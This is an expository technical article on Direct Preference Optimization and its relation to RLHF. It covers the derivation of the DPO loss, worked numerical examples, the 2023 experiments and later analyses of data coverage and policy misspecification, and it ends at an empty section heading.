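# Direct Preference Optimization and the use of self-rewarding scores in its objective

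## How language models are trained on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Standard DPO uses only which response in each pair was preferred. Many later variants add a score for how much better the preferred response is or how reliable the label is, and some compute that score with the model being trained. The effect of this score depends on where it enters the training objective. DPO takes most of that objective from RLHF, so this section begins with RLHF.

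### The probability of a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response. A model seen this way is a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

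The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for a response of several hundred tokens, so in practice people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Each term is zero or negative because no probability exceeds 1, so adding tokens never raises the total. If every token had probability 0.5, a response of 20 tokens would have a log-probability of about −14 and a response of 200 tokens about −139, even if the longer response were a much better answer.

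Raw log-probability is therefore a poor measure of quality, so preference training compares it with the log-probability of the same response under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training began. The difference, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is called the log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The subtraction cancels much of the effect of length, but not all of it, because the log-ratio is itself a sum over tokens and a long response has more terms in which a difference can build up.

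### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but counting only the response tokens. The resulting model usually serves as both the starting point for preference training and the reference model.

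Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example raises the probability of the tokens in one response but gives no information about which responses to avoid. Demonstrations are also expensive to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

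### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The best-documented early collection was made for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

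To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how the labels come about. RLHF normally takes the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength and that a response wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, gives

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

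The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the rewards gives 0.5, or even odds. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Negative gaps mirror positive ones, since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The curve flattens towards both ends, so going from a gap of 3 to a gap of 4 adds only about three percentage points.

The modeled preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore leaves the preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

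The model also implies that labellers will sometimes disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and two labellers judged independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6, with each labeller picking the lower-reward response roughly one time in six. This is only a crude estimate, because real pairs range from obvious to nearly tied. Still, a data set of human preferences plausibly contains many labels that favour the lower-reward response, and they can't be identified from a single binary label per pair.

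The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent preferences that don't fit on a single scale. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no assignment of rewards fits their choices. Nor can the model represent two groups of labellers with opposite tastes, whom it would treat as one noisy group. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right. Ouyang and colleagues describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

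### Fitting a reward model

The first step of RLHF after SFT is to turn the pairs into a function that can score any response. This function is the explicit reward model. Typically it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x, y)$ in place of next-token probabilities, where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. Training minimises the negative log-probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed labels. For a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

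$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher and to 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher, but rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little.

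Each label records only which of two responses was preferred, but the fitted rewards also reflect how much better one response is than another, because the reward model is fitted to thousands of pairs at once. A kind of response that nearly always wins gets a high reward, and one that wins slightly more than half the time gets a reward just above those of its rivals.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on responses to about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping every comparison from one prompt in a single training example solved this. In a cross-validation test, their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by held-out labellers.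 Labellers agree with each other about 73% of the time, so this accuracy is close to the best one could expect. The reward model is still far from a perfect measure of quality, and the next step optimises the language model heavily against it.

### Maximising reward without drifting too far

The second step trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

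$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average log-ratio, taken over responses sampled from the policy:

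$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when the policy gives high probability to responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

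For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the first has a reward 1 higher than the second. Moving the policy to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.4 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.37. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this move is 0.04, much less than the gain in reward. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the policy does better to stay closer to the reference.

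The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference model's output, and its scores mean little for other kinds of text. Without the penalty, training tends to find text that scores highly for reasons unrelated to quality. Lambert lists long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because of some quirk in the reward model. In more extreme cases, the model switches languages or produces nonsense. The usual name for this problem is over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because maximising reward alone would lead the model to give a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

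The penalty reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. A model can also lose some abilities despite the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used it and still saw their model get worse at some standard language benchmarks, though they recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

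### Proximal Policy Optimization

The policy cannot be trained on this objective the way the reward model is trained on its loss, because responses are sampled as discrete tokens and gradients do not pass back through sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the policy generate a batch of responses and the reward model score them. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

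The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It uses a value model, another network that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. The actual result minus this prediction is called the advantage. PPO also caps each update. For every token, it divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the batch, and it ignores any further gain once this ratio has left a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops increasing the probability of a token with positive advantage once that probability has risen by 20%. Unlike the KL penalty, which limits the total distance from the reference model over the whole run, this cap limits the movement within one batch.

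The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the output of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3.

### Labels from a model

The labels can also come from a language model, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic introduced the term with its Constitutional AI method. The model reads the two responses, often together with a written principle, and picks the better one; the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Lambert estimates that such a label costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels.

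### What RLHF costs

Cheaper labels do not reduce the computation needed for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. With PPO, this stage involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, single out the value model as a source of extra computation and memory use. Newer algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), do not need a value model. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, which requires more sampling.

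Sampling also adds to the compute required. Supervised training processes all the tokens of a known response in one pass, but generation produces them one at a time, and the policy must generate fresh responses as it changes. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives some idea of the scale. According to Lambert, a full sweep of learning rates for the DPO stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. These figures don't directly compare DPO with RLHF, because the two stages did different jobs and the reinforcement learning used automatically checkable answers instead of a preference reward model, but they show how much compute a stage built on sampling can use.

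PPO requires tuning β, the learning rate, and settings of its own, such as the clipping range and how the value model is trained. The Olmo 3 developers wrote that theory gives little guidance on choosing settings, particularly for reinforcement learning, so they had to run multiple experiments to find good ones for each base model. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable. They proposed DPO to remove the separate reward model and the sampling loop by training the policy directly on preference pairs with a single classification loss.

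## The DPO objective and its derivation

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. This objective has an exact solution, already known before DPO, that gives the best policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to get, for any policy, a reward function under which that policy is best. A loss for training a reward model can therefore train the policy directly.

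### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so both parts of the RLHF objective fit into a single average over the policy's responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

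$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function $Z(x)$, and the distribution that results is $\pi^*$:

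$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, derive a formula of the same form by using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities add up to 1.

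The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose again that there are two responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and that the first one's reward is higher by 1. At β = 2, the first response becomes about 1.65 times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the first response's probability is more than 0.9999.

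$Z(x)$ has one term for each possible response. It is easy to compute when there are only two, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, which is far too many to sum over. $Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, so it could be estimated by sampling. But at β = 0.1, increasing a response's reward by 1 multiplies $\exp(r/\beta)$ by about 22,000, so rare high-reward responses dominate the average and a small sample will usually miss them.

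### From the reward to a loss on the policy

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term needs only two log-probabilities. The second contains the sum that nobody can compute, but it has the same value for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so when both responses answer the same prompt, the second term cancels:

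$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell^*(y_1) - \ell^*(y_2)]\big), \qquad \ell^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\ell^*$ is the log-ratio under the best policy. That policy is still unknown, because it depends on the unknown reward behind the labels. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, the same principle that fits a reward model in RLHF. Write the implicit reward of a response as β times its log-ratio,

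$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_\theta(y), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the reward gap as $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

with the average taken over the preference pairs. It is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the output of a separate network.

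The loss has no explicit KL penalty. Instead, β sets how large a log-ratio is needed for a given reward. Suppose labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The policy matches this preference when the two responses' log-ratios differ by 10 at β = 0.1, or by 2 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore fits the same labels with less movement away from the reference model.

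A training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. The reference log-probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once before training. According to Lambert, this reduces peak memory by 50%.

### What the cancellation saves

Other methods start from the same closed form but train on one scored response at a time, so they can't cancel $Z(x)$ by subtracting one response's reward from another's. According to *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), a method named DRO trains a second network to predict a scaled $\log Z(x)$ for each prompt. The paper's own method estimates $Z(x)$ from data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every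 prompt, so the partition function becomes a known constant, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, or about 2,200 at β = 0.1. This method needs numerical rewards, including some for the reference model's own responses, whereas DPO only needs to know which response won.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, acts as a baseline in PPO. Subtracting it does not change the best policy, but leaving it out can make the gradient estimates very noisy. DPO needs no baseline, but PPO implementations approximate this one with a learned value model, or with the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, which amounts to a single-sample estimate.

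Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of the objective for full rankings of several responses. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, and $Z(x)$ cancels for the same reason as in the pairwise case.

### Why this form of reward loses nothing

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as β times a log-ratio loses no generality, even though most reward functions don't have this form. Every reward function is equivalent to one that does, meaning that the two differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under Bradley–Terry, so preference data can't be used to distinguish them. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

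By the theorem, each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the set produces this member. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the set, and by the formula for the reward it equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If there were a second such member, its policy would have to equal the first policy times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that factor must be 1, so the two members are the same.

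Suppose the two responses from before, each with reference probability 0.5, have rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then $\log Z(x)$ is 0.62, and subtracting it from each reward leaves 0.38 and −0.62. These are the log-ratios, relative to the reference, of a policy with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If the rewards were 11 and 10, $\log Z(x)$ would be 10.62 and the policy would be the same.

A policy and its reference model therefore define a reward function that can score any response. This is what the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, means. The theorem shows which rewards this form can represent, but not whether a trained policy's implicit reward is accurate.

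### The gradient and its weight

The slope of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The parameters affect $m$ only through the policy's two log-probabilities, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight, and it sets how hard the pair pushes. (The derivation in the paper's appendix prints the two responses in the wrong order inside the sigmoid, while the main text has them right.)

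Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Every reward gap is then 0, every pair has a loss of 0.69, and every gradient weight is 0.5. As training goes on, the weights spread out. A pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05 and hardly moves the policy, while a pair with a gap of −3 has a weight of 0.95. The reference model does not appear in the bracket, so it affects the update only through this weight.

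Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can make the language model degenerate. They tested a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient on the rejected term. When that coefficient is 1, the baseline's gradient is the DPO gradient with a constant weight, so the comparison is apt. On the summarisation task, the baseline produced text such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant weight keeps driving it down, whereas the DPO weight shrinks as the gap grows.

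The explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it consists of only two sample outputs. Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were mostly meaningless. They did not test how much weighting is enough, or whether a different weighting function would work as well.

### One pair in numbers

Take a preference pair with β = 0.1 and these log-probabilities:

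| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −55 | −52 | −3 | −0.3 |

The reward gap is $m = 0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.5$, so under the implicit rewards the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$. The loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. The gap has grown from 0 since the start of training, which has reduced the pair's weight by about a quarter from its initial 0.5.

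If the labeller had preferred the other response, the gap would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. With the original label but β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a gap of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a weight of 0.076, leaving little loss to reduce on this pair.

The chosen response's log-probability is 10 higher than the rejected response's under the reference model and 15 higher under the policy. Only the difference of 5 enters the loss, so shifting both policy log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change it. If both were 4 lower, at −44 and −59, the chosen response would be less likely than under the reference model, but the loss would still be 0.474.

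### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The claim that DPO and RLHF end at the same policy is separate from the claim that this policy is the best one for the reward behind the labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of the first. If the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the best policies, and optimisation is exact, then training a reward model first leads to the same policy, because maximum likelihood gives the same answer however one parametrises the model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the second, assuming unlimited data, exact optimisation, and model classes that contain the true reward and the best policy. These results rest on four premises.

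The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability of a label depends only on a difference of rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The model also gives the loss its sigmoid, so that the loss is lowest where the implicit reward gap equals the true one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the cancellation requires only the dependence on a difference, and uses the same difference in other preference models. If real preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, RLHF suffers too, because its reward model normally relies on the same assumption. Swamy and colleagues adopt the assumption for most of their analysis but call it unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters.

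The derivation assumes that the policy network can express the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The closed form is the best among all probability distributions over responses, but a network with a limited number of parameters can produce only some of them. If it cannot produce $\pi^*$, substituting $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^*$ is no longer exact. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the network can express, where "closest" gives more weight to pairs of responses that are compared more often in the data. The result therefore depends on how the comparisons were collected.

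The DPO loss constrains the policy only on responses that appear in the preference pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data compare only A with B. A policy with probabilities of 0.675, 0.225 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, because both make A three times as likely as B. But the first policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.12, and the second's is 1.39. RLHF measures its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it would produce the second policy only if the reward model scored C highly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs data covering every response that any policy might produce, while RLHF needs such coverage only for policies near the reference. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend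 fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model. This brings the reference closer to the data but does not add comparisons.

The closed form describes only the optimal policy, not the policies that training produces before reaching it. Two methods with the same optimum can still differ at every earlier point, and in practice training stops after a few passes over a finite data set. The optimum may not exist at finite log-ratios. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts an earlier warning that DPO may drift towards policies that always give the same response.

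Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation needs a fifth premise, that the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has a reference log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one and a true reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The best policy closes only 0.5/0.1 = 5 of that gap in log-probability, so the rejected response stays more likely.

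The arithmetic is right, but RLHF and DPO are still equivalent. Replacing the reward difference with a difference of log-ratios is an identity that holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours. In this example, both methods have their optimum at a difference of −5. Shi and colleagues need no condition on the reference model's ranking for their result, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases. Yang and colleagues' condition identifies when the shared optimum agrees with the labels. This matters because a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy has come to prefer the chosen response.

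### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models are small by present standards, and the results matter now mostly because they led to DPO's early adoption.

The first task was to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. The policy was GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on reviews. It generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which were two to eight tokens long, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, giving six pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure both reward and KL divergence. They made 22 training runs across the methods, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and four different KL targets for PPO. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier. That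 version had the same objective as DPO and better information, so its lower score is most likely due to weak optimisation by PPO in this setting, and a better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and existing human preferences between summaries. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their output with human-written summaries. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, but DPO did not. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β. On news articles, which were not in either method's training data, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

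DPO's measured lead over PPO in summarization depends on the judge and the wording of the judge's prompt. The researchers asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries from the two methods, and the volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when its prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt, which would have put PPO ahead. The researchers used the concise prompt for the main results because it agreed better with people.

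The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, about 170,000 conversations that each end in a preference pair. No suitable fine-tuned model existed, so the researchers made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the test set. It did about as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, in which the model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks one. The experiment had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. GPT-4 also made obvious mistakes as a judge. When it compared two answers to "what is 7 plus 2", it preferred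 the data set's answer of 11 to a rambling DPO response that correctly gave 9.

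## Where DPO and RLHF give different results

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the data leave out possible responses, the network cannot express the best policy, or training stops short of the optimum. These conditions mostly put DPO at a disadvantage, but much of that disadvantage disappears when DPO trains on fresh responses from the policy. Preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model cause little difference between the methods, because both normally assume it.

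### Responses missing from the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, take the coverage problem to an extreme. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The data contain a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

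$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one with 1, 0 and 0, although it usually gives a response that nobody has judged. RLHF cannot produce the first policy, because its best policy never gives a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

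The example is artificial because a real language model gives every response some probability, however small, and because the loss reaches zero only if the first response is certain to win. Song and colleagues drop the assumption of a certain win and show that a small error in the implicit rewards is enough to shift probability to the third response. If the implicit rewards of both covered responses are 0.05 too low, the loss stays the same, but at β = 0.1 their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, which leaves 39% for the third response.

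RLHF partly protects against this. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, and the trained policy must score at least as well as the reference model on the RLHF objective, so the policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in average reward. If all rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, that gain is at most $2R'$, and the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. Developers can enforce limits on rewards by clipping or normalising them. But the bound is loose. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a KL divergence of 20, enough for a policy to always give a response that the reference model would produce about once in 500 million attempts.

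Xu and colleagues saw the problem in a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. The reward model also scored some of these responses too highly, so PPO's advantage came from the KL penalty applied to PPO's own samples.

One fix is to add that penalty to DPO. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, combines the usual DPO loss on preference pairs with a KL term estimated from responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model, but it does have to sample during training. On the Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still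 fell short of published PPO results, so poor control of the KL divergence probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

Full coverage doesn't guarantee a good result either. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO makes the policy worse even though the reference model gives three responses equal probability, the preference data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact.

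Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0, each response has a probability of 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy cannot favour both over C.

DPO fits each pair's implicit reward gap to its true reward gap. The implicit gap is βθ between A and C, 2βθ between A and B, and −βθ between B and C. No single θ can match all three true gaps, so the result depends on which pairs are common in the data. The following results are for β = 5 and data with only one kind of pair.

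| Pair compared | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.94 |
| A and B | −0.1 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| B and C | −0.4 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 1.16 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, even though the labels follow the distribution implied by the true rewards. RLHF with the true reward would choose θ of about −0.1 regardless of the mix of pairs. DPO trained only on comparisons of B with C achieves a higher average reward than RLHF, but the gain is too small to offset the larger KL penalty for moving further from the reference policy.

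The proposed fix, AuxDPO, is based on how RLHF uses rewards near the reference model. There, the RLHF update depends only on the average, over responses, of each reward times the gradient of that response's log-probability. In the example, these gradients are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 would cancel out and leave the policy unchanged. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of those rewards and −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express exactly by setting θ to −0.1.

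AuxDPO adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data, and a penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that would not change the RLHF policy. The numbers can then account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. In the example, the numbers for A and B must be equal, so comparisons of A with B determine θ even if comparisons of A with C are far more common. The data must still include some comparisons of A with B.

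Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, the gap narrowed, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two other offline losses but not with RLHF, so the experiments do not show that it recovers the RLHF policy in a real language model. The theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference. It is unclear how often a network with billions of parameters is as constrained as the one in the example.

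### DPO against PPO in 2024

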